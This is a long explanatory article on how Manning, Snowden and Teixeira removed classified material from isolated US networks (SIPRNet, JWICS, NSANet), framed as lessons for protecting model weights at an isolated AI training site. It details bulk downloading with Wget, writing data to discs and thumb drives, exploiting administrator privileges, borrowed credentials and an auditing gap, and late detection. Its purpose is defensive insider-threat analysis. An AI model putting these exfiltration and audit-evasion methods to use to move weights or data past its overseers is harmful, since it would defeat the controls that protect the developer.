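# How Manning, Snowden and Teixeira took data out of isolated classified networks, and what follows for an isolated AI training site

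## Isolated classified networks and the three leaks in brief

Between 2010 and 2023, three people with valid US security clearances took classified material out of government computer networks that have no open connection to the internet. Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. Edward Snowden was a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and Jack Teixeira was a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. All three were insiders, people whose jobs gave them authorised access. An AI developer that cuts a training site off from outside networks still has to guard against insiders. Such a site would protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

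### The networks and what they carry

The US government classifies information by the harm its release could reasonably be expected to do to national security. Information Review Task Force 2, the Defense Department team that assessed the damage from Snowden's leak, describes three levels: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Some material also belongs to a compartment, which only people with a further specific approval can access. This material is called sensitive compartmented information (SCI).

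SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, carries material up to Secret. The Defense Department built it in the mid-1990s. After Manning's leak, two senior officials, Takai and Ferguson (2011), compared it to a classified internet in their *Joint Statement for the Record* to the Senate. It connected about 2,000 department locations and had 400,000 to 500,000 users in the department, each of whom needed a Secret clearance. Every connection was "physically protected and cryptographically isolated", meaning that locks and guards protected the equipment and encryption made the traffic between sites unreadable to anyone who tapped a line. Each organisation ran its own local network and chose what to share with the rest, mostly on web pages that a search engine could find.

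Some content on SIPRNet was password-protected. Thomas Ferguson, an intelligence official, explained at the hearing published as the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012) that the owner of each site decided who could enter it. Anyone on the network could open whatever had no password. This openness was deliberate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government pressed its agencies to share what they knew, because a failure to share had helped the attackers. One result was that an analyst with an Army brigade in Iraq could open a diplomatic cable from Reykjavik about a dispute between Iceland, Britain and the Netherlands. Manning did so, according to the Army Court of Criminal Appeals opinion in *United States v. Manning* (FindLaw).

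JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, is the equivalent for Top Secret and sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and the Defense Intelligence Agency runs it. *TS SCI Videoconferencing*, an official description of one service on the network, describes JWICS as a wide area network that connects separate, protected SCI enclaves at different sites. It began as the core network of military intelligence, but its use has since broadened. Suzanne White, the agency's deputy director, said in the Department of Defense's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh* that people now used it as "the daily system", in some cases to avoid switching to SIPRNet. Part-time forces also have it. *Intelligence communications systems migrate worldwide* (Bultman, 2017) reported on a project to merge the older JWICS installations of the Air Force and the Air National Guard.

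NSANet is narrower. It is the NSA's own internal network, and Snowden took material from both it and JWICS.

### Clearance, need to know and the SCIF

A clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person is fit to handle information up to a given level. A second rule, need to know, limits each cleared person to the information their assigned work requires. The most sensitive material also has to stay in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a guarded room or building that only people with the right clearance may enter unescorted.

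When an officer in a SCIF holds a Top Secret report on paper and a colleague asks to see it, the officer only has to judge whether the colleague's task requires the report, because everyone in the room has a clearance. Executive Order 12968 of 1995 defines need to know as this kind of decision, made by an authorised holder about a prospective recipient.

When an analyst finds a report through a search engine, no officer decides whether the analyst needs it, unless someone has already restricted access with a password or an access list. The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), the inquiry into Teixeira's unit, concluded that the older definition of need-to-know had become insufficient as digital information grew. Some people in the unit believed that a clearance and a JWICS account gave them permission to read anything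 they could find there. Computer specialists like Teixeira needed access to the system to maintain it, but they could do that without reading the intelligence on it.

Takai and Ferguson told the Senate that most access controls on SIPRNet relied on passwords, which took a lot of labour to administer by the thousand, and that it was difficult to determine who should have access in the first place. Better technology could keep a financial analyst away from large amounts of intelligence, but not a general intelligence analyst, who has to read enormous amounts to do the job. Even a properly applied need-to-know rule gives such an analyst wide access. Manning's account supports this. In the court statement published in *Transcript* (O'Brien, 2013), Manning described having unlimited access to two databases of military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, and looking "anywhere and everywhere for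 information", as the work demanded.

A SCIF's walls and guards keep uncleared people out, but they don't by themselves stop cleared people from taking material out. Preventing that depends on whether anyone checks what they carry when they leave, and on who controls the printers and disc drives inside.

### What isolation blocks and what it leaves open

People often describe all such networks as air-gapped, as Manning did when writing in an online chat in May 2010 that "the air gap has been penetrated". In its opinion on FindLaw, the court explained the term as the separation between standalone networks and the wider internet. A stricter definition is more useful here, in which an air gap separates a computer or network from all outside networks, so that data passes only by physical media or through a controlled transfer point.

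If a network's machines are all in one building and connect only to one another, a thief who wants the data has to get into that building or recruit someone who works there, so one staff list covers nearly everyone who might pose a threat. SIPRNet also had no open path to the internet, but it ran through about 2,000 locations, and a person at any of them could search what the others had posted. A page without a password was therefore only as well protected as the least secure room on the network.

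Both arrangements are strong against an outsider who tries to connect from a distance, because there is no ordinary route in. An attacker may still get malicious code carried across on a disc or drive. Ferguson told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the Defense Department had given most of its attention to intruders from outside. In the war zones, where speed mattered, commanders accepted weaker controls on users partly because those users had passed background investigations.

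An insider at a terminal already has access and can copy files, print them, photograph them, or remember them and write them down later. These methods differ greatly in capacity. Manning fitted the complete set of incident reports from both wars, compressed, onto one rewritable disc, while a handwritten note holds a paragraph or two. But even a short note can contain something worth stealing, and technology can do little to stop people from remembering what they read. Corin Stone, an official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, told the same hearing that the system ultimately depends on trusting individuals, whether they get a secret from a computer, a document or a briefing.

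An organisation cannot simply ban copying, because work on an isolated network usually requires moving some data across the boundary. US forces in Iraq used removable media, such as writable discs and USB drives, to move information from American systems to those of coalition partners. The NSA appointed data transfer agents, whom the Department of Defense Inspector General defined in a 2016 audit as people approved to move data to or from a system on such media. An air-gapped network in daily use therefore has insiders who are authorised to move data across the gap.

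### The three leaks

Manning deployed to Iraq in October 2009. Over the following months she copied war reports, diplomatic cables and assessments of Guantanamo detainees from SIPRNet onto compact discs. She took the discs from the SCIF to her living quarters and sent material to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. The total came to more than 700,000 military and State Department documents plus some battlefield video, according to MPR News' *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014).

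Snowden worked at an NSA site in Hawaii as a contract systems administrator. This made him a privileged user, meaning someone with more access than an ordinary user needs. He later moved to a contract analyst's job there. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) dates the start of his mass downloading to July 2012 and puts the total at more than 1.5 million documents. He flew to Hong Kong in May 2013, and the first newspaper stories based on his material appeared in June.

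Snowden's case is the most disputed of the three. The House Intelligence Committee interviewed neither him nor his co-workers, relying on officials who had read reports of interviews with his colleagues, and it got JWICS's name wrong. Its announcement, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), gave the 1.5 million figure as an estimate. The Department of Defense Inspector General used about the same number, for a period beginning in August 2012, but both figures may well come from the same government reconstruction. Snowden called the committee's report "rifled with obvious falsehoods", according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is "Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods"* (2016); the disputed points included his education and an injury from his Army training. The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad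 Snowden Report*, an essay on the earlier public summary, called that summary one-sided and "aggressively dishonest". The identity of the networks is more certain than the count, since Information Review Task Force 2 also named NSANet and JWICS.

How Snowden carried the files out is less clear. The committee's report mentions a transfer to removable media, but the details are blacked out in the public version. Motherboard reported that he left with thumb drives.

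Teixeira maintained computer systems at Otis Air National Guard Base and received his Top Secret clearance, with access to compartmented information, in June 2021. According to the Department of the Air Force Inspector General, the FBI assessed that he began posting classified information on Discord, an online chat platform, as early as February 2022. At first he posted rewritten paragraphs. Around January 2023 he began posting photographs of documents that he had reportedly taken home because he feared being caught transcribing at work. The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023.

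| Person | Job | Network | Period | Material | Means of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning | Army intelligence analyst, Iraq | SIPRNet | Late 2009 to spring 2010 | More than 700,000 documents, including war reports, cables and detainee assessments; battlefield video | Writable compact discs, carried to living quarters |
| Edward Snowden | Contract systems administrator, later contract analyst, NSA Hawaii | NSANet and JWICS | July or August 2012 to May 2013 | An estimated 1.5 million documents on intelligence and defence | Removable media; thumb drives, according to press reports |
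| Jack Teixeira | Computer technician, Massachusetts Air National Guard | JWICS | From February 2022; arrest in April 2023 | Intelligence documents, including some on a current war and troop locations | Rewritten text; documents taken home and photographed |

Each leak went through four steps: access, gathering, removal and detection. All three leakers had access through their jobs. Manning had it to read intelligence for the Army, while Teixeira and, for most of the period, Snowden had it to keep computers running.

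Gathering means finding and collecting material within that access, and software can do much of it. Manning and Snowden both used Wget, a free program that downloads files in bulk, whereas Teixeira's colleagues saw him reading intelligence pages on screen and, once, taking notes.

Isolation makes a leak harder at one step, getting the material out. An insider on an ordinary office network might send files out over the internet, but on an isolated network the material has to leave on a physical object or in somebody's head. The organisation can therefore act on the drives, printers and doors the material passes through, but it can do nothing once the material is outside.

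All three leaks were detected late. Adrian Lamo, a hacker Manning had confided in online, reported her to law enforcement on 25 May 2010, months after her first uploads. Snowden's employer reported him to NSA security on 5 June 2013, the day the first story ran. Members of Teixeira's unit knew of as many as four incidents, but security officials received only a much reduced version of the concerns. The Department of the Air Force Inspector General judged that a full report could have shortened the leak by several months.

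## Manning: writable discs on a widely shared network

Chelsea Manning enlisted in the Army in October 2007 and trained as an all-source intelligence analyst, a soldier who combines many kinds of reports into assessments for commanders. She served in Iraq at Forward Operating Base Hammer with a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division. She appears in court papers as Bradley Manning, the name she went by until August 2013.

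Manning's own account of the leak is the fullest. On 28 February 2013 she pleaded guilty to ten of the 22 charges against her, nearly all in a reduced form, and read the military court a long statement, which O'Brien transcribed. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2013), her lawyer later released a redacted copy, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation released an audio recording. She gave the statement voluntarily and under oath, and the judge warned her that a falsehood could lead to a perjury charge. But she had a strong incentive to present her conduct as open and well-meant. Still, Courthouse News reported that most of the basic facts were undisputed before the trial began. The two sides disagreed mainly about which crimes those facts amounted to.

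### What an analyst in Iraq could read

The two war-report databases open to Manning made up the Combined Information Data Network Exchange (CIDNE), US Central Command's system for operational reporting. Manning often worked with significant activity reports, short entries on single events such as a roadside bomb or an exchange of fire. A platoon radioed the event to its company headquarters, each level of command above could add or correct details, and the report was usually final within a day or two. Thousands of soldiers, civilians and contractors used the databases.

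Manning's job was to find patterns in these reports by counting them, plotting them on maps and identifying trends, so she needed all of them, not only the latest few. But she also kept access to reports she no longer needed. At Fort Drum in New York, she had worked with the Afghan reports because the Army planned to send her brigade to Afghanistan. When the orders changed to Iraq, she removed the Afghan data from the tool she was building, but in Iraq she could still open the entire Afghan database.

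The diplomatic cables reached SIPRNet by a different route. Charlie Wisecarver, a former chief technology officer of the State Department, testified at the trial that the Defense Department led a programme after the September 2001 attacks to share the State Department's reporting more widely within the military, Courthouse News reported. The programme started in 2003 as Horizontal Fusion and three years later became Net-Centric Diplomacy, a database of cables that SIPRNet users could search through a web portal. Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's under secretary for management, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had asked for this and paid for it.

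The State Department did not put all its cables on SIPRNet. It controlled their distribution with captions. NODIS, for "no distribution", restricted the most sensitive cables to authorised recipients, while SIPDIS released a cable to all of SIPRNet. Kennedy said the database held about 250,000 cables. Over the same period, the department sent 2.4 million to other agencies through other channels.

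Senator Susan Collins asked Kennedy why an analyst in Iraq could read cables about countries unrelated to the work there. He replied that it would be a grave mistake for the State Department to try to decide which private or lieutenant, in any of 65 agencies, should get which cable. Each agency that received the cables had to control its own people's access. But the Defense Department left that choice to each site's owner, so each department relied on somebody else to pick the readers. Marguerite Coffey, who ran the State Department's security review after the leak, testified that she knew of no password or similar requirement for the database, according to O'Brien's transcript of the hearing. Manning's lawyers said that at least a million government employees could read the cables. Wisecarver could not confirm that figure, but said that 20,000 people in the State Department alone had access.

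In late December 2009 Captain Steven Lim, of the brigade's intelligence section, e-mailed a link to the portal to the section's analysts and officers, including Manning, and told them to use the cables in their work. Manning read nearly every cable on Iraq, then went on to others she was curious about.

A login alone might not have kept Manning out. The CIA ran a site on SIPRNet, the World Intelligence Review, that required readers to register and sign in to see most of its material. Manning had an account there in her own name. In a *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013), Cathryn Strobl, a software developer who worked on the site, described its records of Manning's visits from February to April 2010. The documents Manning opened included a Secret memorandum. The account let the CIA record what she read but didn't limit her to material about Iraq.

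### From backup disc to upload

The Army had taught Manning at Fort Drum to back up her work, and in Iraq she had good reason to, because the analysts' laptops often crashed. She kept copies on paper, on the laptops and on a shared drive. She put larger sets of data on rewritable compact discs, which she labelled with their content and classification and left in the conference room of the SCIF. Other analysts could use them when the network connection failed.

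In late December 2009 she began to save all the significant activity reports from both wars in this way. She exported a month of reports at a time in the background while she did other work, and each country took about a week. According to her statement, she intended only a backup at that stage and decided later to release the reports. But the Army Court of Criminal Appeals, in its opinion on FindLaw, found that she intended to send the records to WikiLeaks when she took them, and noted that she had searched government databases for material WikiLeaks was asking for. In either case, a colleague would have seen an analyst saving reports she used every day onto a labelled disc.

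On 8 January 2010 Manning put the disc in the cargo pocket of her uniform and walked out of the SCIF with it at the end of her shift. She copied the data onto her personal laptop in her quarters. She returned the disc to the conference room at the start of her next shift, so nothing was missing. Her statement does not describe any search when she left or when she returned.

She then moved the files to a memory card for her camera and took it to the United States on leave. From her aunt's house in Maryland, she called *The Washington Post*, but thought the woman she spoke to did not take her seriously. She also left a message for *The New York Times*, which nobody answered. On 3 February she uploaded the reports through WikiLeaks' submission page, using Tor, a network that conceals a user's location. In a covering note, she suggested that WikiLeaks hold the material for three months or more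 while it worked out how to release so much data and protect its source.

Back in Iraq, she repeated the process, now uploading from the laptop in her quarters. By her own account, she carried material out on at least seven days between January and May. The dates below come from her statement and guilty plea.

| Material | How she gathered it | Out of the SCIF (2010) | Sent to WikiLeaks (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
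| Iraq and Afghan war reports | Monthly exports from CIDNE | 8 January | 3 February |
| One cable from Reykjavik | Saved singly | 15 February | 15 February |
| Video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad, with rules of engagement | Video from the unit's shared drive; rules found by searching | 15 February | About 21 February |
| Papers on 15 people detained by Iraqi police | Files from her own assignment | 4 March | By 5 March |
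| Guantanamo detainee assessments and an Army report on WikiLeaks | Wget for the assessments | 7–8 March | 8 March |
| Two CIA memoranda | Saved singly | 22 March | 22 March |
| Investigation of an airstrike in Afghanistan | Downloaded from Central Command's site | About 10–12 April | About 10–12 April |
| State Department cables | Wget, 28 March to 9 April | 10 April | On or soon after 10 April |

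WikiLeaks had not acknowledged the war reports, but it published the Reykjavik cable within hours. Manning concluded that the submission page worked and that the earlier files must have arrived.

Saving each document by hand would have been very slow for the two largest sets that followed, so Manning used Wget, a program that takes a list of web addresses and downloads each one in turn with no further action from the user. She downloaded the program on an unclassified laptop in the SCIF, moved it across on a disc and put it in her documents folder on the SIPRNet workstation. For the Guantanamo assessments, she gave it a list of about 700 links. For the cables, she ran several copies in the background over 13 days while she did her daily tasks. She averaged about 19,000 cables a day, or one every four or five seconds around the clock.

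David Shaver, an Army forensic analyst, found more than 149,000 connections to the server in one day. When the judge asked whether a person could make that many without software, he said, "Maybe if they were really dedicated," according to Courthouse News.

The appeals court's account differs from Manning's on two details. It dates her installation of Wget to late March, but she said she used it on 7 March for the Guantanamo files. The charges fit her version better, since O'Brien pairs one of the two counts of adding unauthorised software with those files. The court also wrote that the larger file of cables was corrupted, so Manning could not upload everything. She said the corruption affected only a later update, a disc of cables from March and April that she took out on 3 May. WikiLeaks published the whole collection in 2011, which is hard to explain if the main upload had failed. Manning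 never replaced the corrupted file, because the Army removed her from the SCIF on 8 May after an altercation.

### Why the files fitted on so few discs

Estimates of the number of war reports range from 470,000 (CBS News, quoted in Truthdig's *Bradley Manning Found Not Guilty of Aiding the Enemy*) to about 500,000 (the number on the memory card, according to eWeek's *Army's Lax Security Revealed in Manning Hearing on WikiLeaks Breach*). The reports and about 250,000 cables make up nearly all of the more than 700,000 files in the leak.

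That is a great deal of reading but not much data. A computer stores a letter of plain English text as one byte, and a compact disc holds about 700 million bytes. The Reykjavik cable ran to just over two pages. If that is typical, a cable has about 1,000 words, or 6,000 characters, and the full set comes to

250,000 × 6,000 bytes = 1.5 billion bytes,

which would fill a little over two discs as it stands.

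Compression reduces the size further. Manning used the free program WinRAR and the bzip2 method, which rearranges a block of text so that similar characters sit together, then replaces common patterns with shorter codes. Ordinary prose shrinks to roughly a quarter of its size, so the cables would take up about 375 million bytes, or about half a disc. If the average cable were twice as long, the set would barely need a second disc. The war reports are shorter and use many stock phrases and abbreviations, so they should compress at least as well, and Manning did fit all of them onto one disc. On paper, the cables alone would have filled about half a million pages and weighed around two and a half tonnes.

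Video takes far more space than text, and the files she took included only a few videos.

### Discs and software as ordinary practice

Manning told Adrian Lamo, the hacker who later reported her, that everyone in the unit moved data on unmarked discs and that people openly carried in music and films. "The culture fed opportunities," she wrote. Other evidence supports her. According to CBS News, an Army investigation faulted her immediate supervisors for running a lax SCIF, and military officials said that soldiers could bring in discs to listen to music. eWeek reported from a hearing in December 2011 that analysts loaded music, films and games from Iraqi street markets onto SIPRNet. Captain Casey Fulton, a supervisor of Manning's, testified that the unit had few supervisors, who could not watch everyone every second.

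In the same chat, Manning said she would bring in a disc labelled with something like "Lady Gaga", erase the music and write compressed data in its place. The court statement doesn't mention this and describes discs with proper classification markings, stored in the open. The accounts may concern different discs, since Lamo had asked how she got the cables out and the marked discs held the war reports. But she answered Lamo with "perhaps", and was speaking to a stranger she may have wanted to impress, so the sworn statement is the better source. In either account, the disc attracted no attention because discs went in and out all the time.

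The military allowed removable media in war zones for the sake of speed. Thomas Ferguson of the Defense Department told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that many agencies in the United States had closed off the ports for removable media a decade or more earlier, but that war zones were the exception. "We took a risk," he said. The department had already shut off thumb drives by the time of the leak, but disc writers still worked, and a disc could easily hold the files Manning took. An internal review afterwards found that units in the field relied too much on removable media, and the department later disabled disc-writing on most SIPRNet machines.

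Some common practices were not permitted. The network's acceptable use policy prohibited unauthorised software, and an Army regulation prohibited free programs without approval. Manning brought in both WinRAR and Wget from the unclassified network, and she said she made no attempt to hide WinRAR. Both programs ran on the workstation, which had no technical barrier to prevent an analyst from adding software. Prosecutors based their two software charges on Wget alone, although WinRAR had come in by the same route.

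The Army blamed some of the people responsible for the SCIF. O'Brien's *Investigations* cites a press report that the Army's inquiry found Manning's supervisors had not followed procedures for securing it. Captain Thomas Cherepko, the brigade's information security officer, testified that a general had sent him a letter about his failings there.

### Whether she bypassed a control

The dispute at trial concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It applies to a person who "exceeds authorized access", which the law defines as using permitted access to a computer to obtain information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain". Manning admitted taking the cables and sending them to WikiLeaks but denied that she had exceeded her access in doing so.

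Prosecutors first argued that Manning had exceeded her access by using the network for a forbidden purpose. Colonel Denise Lind, the trial judge, rejected that reading in a ruling of 8 June 2012, transcribed by O'Brien. She held that the law covered breaches of limits on access, such as opening off-limits files, but not misuse of information a person was allowed to see. Prosecutors then argued that Manning had exceeded her access by downloading the cables with a program she had no permission to use.

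Her lawyers answered in a *Renewed Motion to Dismiss for Failure to State an Offense* (2012) that the government did not dispute Manning's authorisation to see every item she took. They compared using Wget to reading a cable in Firefox when the Army had approved only Internet Explorer. A soldier who did that would break a rule about software but would still be entitled to read the cable. They also pointed out that the Army had approved Wget for some of its own servers.

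Prosecutors also claimed, according to Courthouse News, that Manning hacked into servers, cracked codes and designed an automated process. For the cables, the evidence supports only the claim about an automated process. Gerald Mundy, a State Department manager, examined the firewall logs, and the two sides agreed on what his testimony would be. He found no evidence that Manning "used any tools to defeat the firewall protection". Witnesses at the earlier hearing had said that the cables needed no password and that no rule prohibited downloading them.

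Lind still convicted her on this charge, ruling that the way she got the cables broke the use policy. The appeals court agreed in 2018. It read the word "so" in the definition to mean "in that manner", and reasoned that Wget went around the portal and contacted the server directly. The court said the case would have raised a different issue if Manning had clicked through the portal to each of the 75 classified cables named in the charge. The digital-rights group EFF had argued in a brief supporting her appeal that breaking a written policy on software is not a crime under this law, and that ruling otherwise would turn breaches of an employer's computer rules into federal offences.

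The courts' legal conclusion is compatible with Mundy's testimony. The portal let users find and open cables, but it did not restrict access to them. Bypassing it let Manning get cables faster, but gave her no documents that she could not already open. The use policy rested on a written promise from each user. Captain Cherepko told investigators that every SIPRNet user had to sign an agreement, but he could not find Manning's.

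According to the appeals court, Manning also asked Julian Assange, the head of WikiLeaks, in March 2010 to help her bypass SIPRNet's security so that she could move around the network anonymously. Lind convicted her of attempting to bypass a network security mechanism. The bypass would have helped her hide her identity, but she did not need it to reach the war reports or the cables, which her own account could already open.

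### Verdict, sentence and commutation

Manning chose trial by judge alone. On 30 July 2013 Lind found her guilty of 20 offences, including six under the Espionage Act, five of stealing government property and one under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Lind acquitted her of aiding the enemy, which carried a possible life sentence, and of a charge over a video of an airstrike in Afghanistan. The leak contained nothing classified above Secret, according to the charge sheets that O'Brien summarised in *Witness*, and some of the material, including the Baghdad helicopter video, was not classified.

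Manning said she wanted to start a public debate about the wars and foreign policy, and that she believed the cables would embarrass the United States without damaging it. Her lawyers argued that the material had proved harmless, while the government said it had endangered military and diplomatic sources. Lind found the leaks heedless enough to be "actually and imminently dangerous to others", Courthouse News reported.

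On the theft charges, the defence argued that Manning had only made copies and that the records had never left the government's possession. The appeals court replied that the government had lost its exclusive use of the records.

The convictions first carried a maximum of 136 years in prison. Lind merged overlapping counts, which lowered the maximum to 90 years, and on 21 August 2013 sentenced Manning to 35 years and a dishonourable discharge. On 17 January 2017 President Barack Obama commuted the prison term to the time she had served plus 120 days, but left the convictions and the discharge in place. The appeals court upheld the convictions in May 2018. It made one small change because it was not convinced that a list of 74,000 military e-mail addresses she had also downloaded was worth more than $1,000.

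## Snowden: a system administrator's privileges at the NSA

Edward Snowden's job was to keep the NSA's computers running, so his account had more privileges than Chelsea Manning's, which could open only what any SIPRNet account could. He has never stood trial, so there is no equivalent of Manning's sworn statement or the testimony at her court-martial. The fullest public account comes from the House Intelligence Committee, whose members wanted him prosecuted. The intelligence agencies blacked out much of it before publication.

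### What an administrator's account can do

On a shared network, each file or folder usually has a list of the accounts that may open it. A system administrator can often change these lists, and can also install software, reset passwords, create accounts and copy a whole drive at once. On many systems, the administrator also manages the logs that record who opened which files.

One person gets so much access because maintenance requires it. Suppose an office replaces an old file server. Somebody has to copy every folder to the new one, carry over the permissions, check that nothing is missing and wipe the original. If the account used for copying can't open the personnel folder, it will skip that folder, and the personnel staff will lose their files when the old server is wiped. So the office uses an account that can read everything. Backups and virus scans need similar access.

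The administrator doesn't have to understand the documents to do this work. But a program has to read a file to copy it, so permission to copy is in practice permission to read. Encryption can separate the two, because the administrator can move encrypted files without being able to read them if somebody else holds the key. That works well for backups but less well for a server that has to search documents or display them as web pages, because the server needs the readable text, and whoever controls the server can usually get that text too.

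Theft by an administrator can also look like ordinary work, because a log would show one account copying thousands of files in a night whether the administrator was replacing a server or stealing the files.

As a contractor in Hawaii, Snowden could change servers that people at other NSA sites depended on. According to the House Intelligence Committee, in June 2012 he installed a software update on a group of classified servers that supported NSA field sites. The update was supposed to fix a vulnerability, but it crashed the servers, and several sites lost access to the network. As far as the committee's account shows, no one else had to approve the change first. A manager complained by e-mail that whoever installed the update had not tested it. Snowden replied to everyone on the message, copied in a senior executive, and received a reprimand.

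### The job in Hawaii

Snowden was a computer technician at the CIA before he joined an NSA contractor in 2009. Dell bought the contractor that year, and he worked on Dell's intelligence contracts until 2013. At the end of March 2012 he moved to Hawaii as a field systems administrator. Most of the NSA's staff there had recently moved to a new building, but the technical support workers stayed in the Kunia "tunnel", an underground site built during the Second World War.

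Snowden's job included moving large numbers of files between internal servers that ran SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. In his memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019), he similarly calls himself a SharePoint administrator and the sole employee of the site's Office of Information Sharing, according to *Exceeding Authorized Access*, an article on the blog of the security company Venafi. The document system he looked after included a newsfeed-like page of classified updates for staff.

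In a September 2013 NPR report carried by Connecticut Public (2013), officials said that Snowden's duties included going to the NSA's intranet site and moving especially sensitive documents. They also said that the documents he leaked, including memoranda, slides, agency reports and court orders, had all been in a file-sharing area on that site, where analysts could read and discuss them. Anyone with a Top Secret clearance and access to compartmented information could open this area. The officials traced the arrangement to the pressure to share intelligence after September 2001, the same pressure that had led to diplomatic cables being put on SIPRNet.

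If the officials were right, Snowden didn't need an administrator's privileges to read what the newspapers had published by then, since a cleared analyst could have opened the same slides. His job mattered because it gave him a legitimate reason to copy documents in bulk. But the officials were speaking three months after the first stories, and according to the later official account, he went well beyond the shared area.

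### How he gathered the files

The House Intelligence Committee says that none of Snowden's methods required advanced computer skills. It says he began mass downloading on 12 July 2012, a few weeks after the argument over the failed update.

Snowden began with Wget and a similar program, DownThemAll. Both were already on the NSA's classified networks, because administrators used them to fetch large numbers of files over slow or unreliable connections. Manning had broken a rule to bring Wget onto SIPRNet, but Snowden did not need to bring it in.

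Wget needs a list of addresses, and Snowden sometimes wrote short scripts to produce one. If an internal site numbered its pages 1, 2, 3, a script could generate the addresses in order and Wget would collect every page. The committee says he took everything he could from the NSA's internal networks and from other intelligence agencies' classified web pages, without trying to pick out programmes that raised privacy concerns.

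He then used his privileges to search other NSA employees' personal network drives, where people keep drafts and working files. The public version of the report doesn't give the number of people affected. Some of them had a say in whether he would get a job he had applied for, and he searched their drives for files on hiring and promotion. This is the clearest case of administrator privileges giving access that an ordinary account did not have.

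The committee also says he asked several co-workers for their security credentials so that he could reach information he was not allowed to see. An NSA memo of 10 February 2014 describes one such case. According to ITPro's *NSA employee resigned after Snowden used his password*, a civilian employee told the FBI that he had used his own password to give Snowden access to classified information on NSANet, although he knew Snowden was not entitled to it. The password belonged to a digital certificate that identified the employee to the network. According to the memo, Snowden captured the password without the employee's knowledge and used it to reach more material. The employee lost his clearance and resigned. The memo also linked a member of the military and a contractor to Snowden's access.

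In an online chat in January 2014, a few weeks before the memo, Snowden denied having stolen passwords or tricked his co-workers. The memo's account is supported by an employee's admission to FBI agents, which ended the employee's career. But the memo is an agency's summary of an interview, and the employee has not testified in court.

In late March 2013 Snowden became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, at the NSA centre that helped defend military networks against foreign hackers. The job gave him access to more documents, and the committee says he later removed many of them.

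| How he got access | What it opened | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cleared account | Shared pages on the NSA intranet; other agencies' classified web pages | Openness to anyone with the right clearance |
| Administrator's privileges | Colleagues' personal network drives | Maintenance work |
| Colleagues' credentials | Information closed to his own account | Co-workers' trust; by the NSA's account, a captured password |
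| Analyst's post from March 2013 | Further documents on NSA networks | A change of employer and role |

### From the network to portable media

Snowden first saved what he collected on his own network drive. A fellow administrator noticed how much space he was using and accepted his explanation, and the copying set off no network alerts because moving data was his job. At this point nothing had left the NSA. The House Intelligence Committee points out that Snowden's permission to move files within the network did not allow him to take them off it. Until he did so, however, the theft looked the same as his authorized work.

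In late August 2012 Snowden asked for a type of workstation that many people at the site already had, so he needed no special approval. The committee says the arrangement left a gap in the NSA's auditing of what users did, which Snowden exploited, and that there is no evidence the agency knew about the gap. Declassification reviewers blacked out most of this passage of the report, including nearly everything about how he moved the files to removable media. A footnote cites an NSA paper on the purpose of a working disc drive and USB port, so the agency evidently looked into why the computer had them.

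According to the committee, Snowden's desk at the new job had no workstation of that type, so to take documents out he went back after hours to his old desk, in a different NSA building about twenty minutes' drive away. The analyst's job gave him no reason to go there. He could gather material from wherever he had an account, but in the committee's version of events he could remove it only from that desk. The committee concluded that a few fairly simple measures, including a rule that two people must approve each transfer to removable media, would have greatly reduced what he took or stopped him.

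Could a collection of that size fit in a pocket? An intelligence official told the committee that 1.5 million documents, printed and stacked, would make a pile more than three miles high. A sheet of paper is about a tenth of a millimetre thick, so three miles (4,800 metres) comes to about 48 million sheets, or some 32 per document. At 3,000 characters to a page, the text alone would take up

48 million × 3,000 bytes = 144 billion bytes.

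That would fill more than 200 compact discs, so Manning's method would have been very laborious. But the text, compressed to a quarter of its size, would need about 36 billion bytes, which fitted on one large thumb drive in 2012. Slides and images take up more room than text, and many of the files were slides, so the real collection may have needed several drives. Even at the government's highest figure, the physical bulk was not much of an obstacle.

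### What the figure of 1.5 million counts

Intelligence agencies assessed that Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents from two networks, NSANet and JWICS. The House Intelligence Committee writes "more than" 1.5 million in some places and "nearly" in another. The figure excludes 374,000 blank documents that he downloaded from an Army message system, which are good evidence that he copied files in bulk rather than choosing them one at a time. He also couldn't have read the rest before he left. At one minute per document, 1.5 million documents would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. The committee thought it likely that he didn't know everything he had.

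Other officials were less definite about the number. In an essay for The Century Foundation, the journalist Barton Gellman quoted Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA at the time, as saying that the agency could count only what Snowden "touched, what he may have downloaded". He also quoted Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, as saying "we assume that he took" everything Snowden could reach. By these accounts, 1.5 million is close to an upper limit on what Snowden took.

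Some of Snowden's defenders dispute what the figure measures. Techdirt's *House Intel Committee Says Snowden's Not A Whistleblower* (2016) argues that he moved 1.5 million documents as part of his job and took far fewer. The objection has some merit, because an administrator's logs would be full of legitimate copying, and an investigator would have to decide afterwards which copies were theft. The July 2012 date has the same weakness, because the first bulk copy in the logs may not be the first one he meant to steal.

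But Techdirt is wrong to treat the matter as settled. The NSA based its account on a forensic reconstruction of Snowden's methods, which the committee cites. The committee also distinguishes between moving files within the network and taking them off it. Transferring files between NSA servers in Hawaii also doesn't easily explain blank messages from an Army system, although a newsfeed for the site might have drawn on other agencies' pages. The reconstruction may well be least reliable for the last step, from workstation to portable drive, because auditing was weak there.

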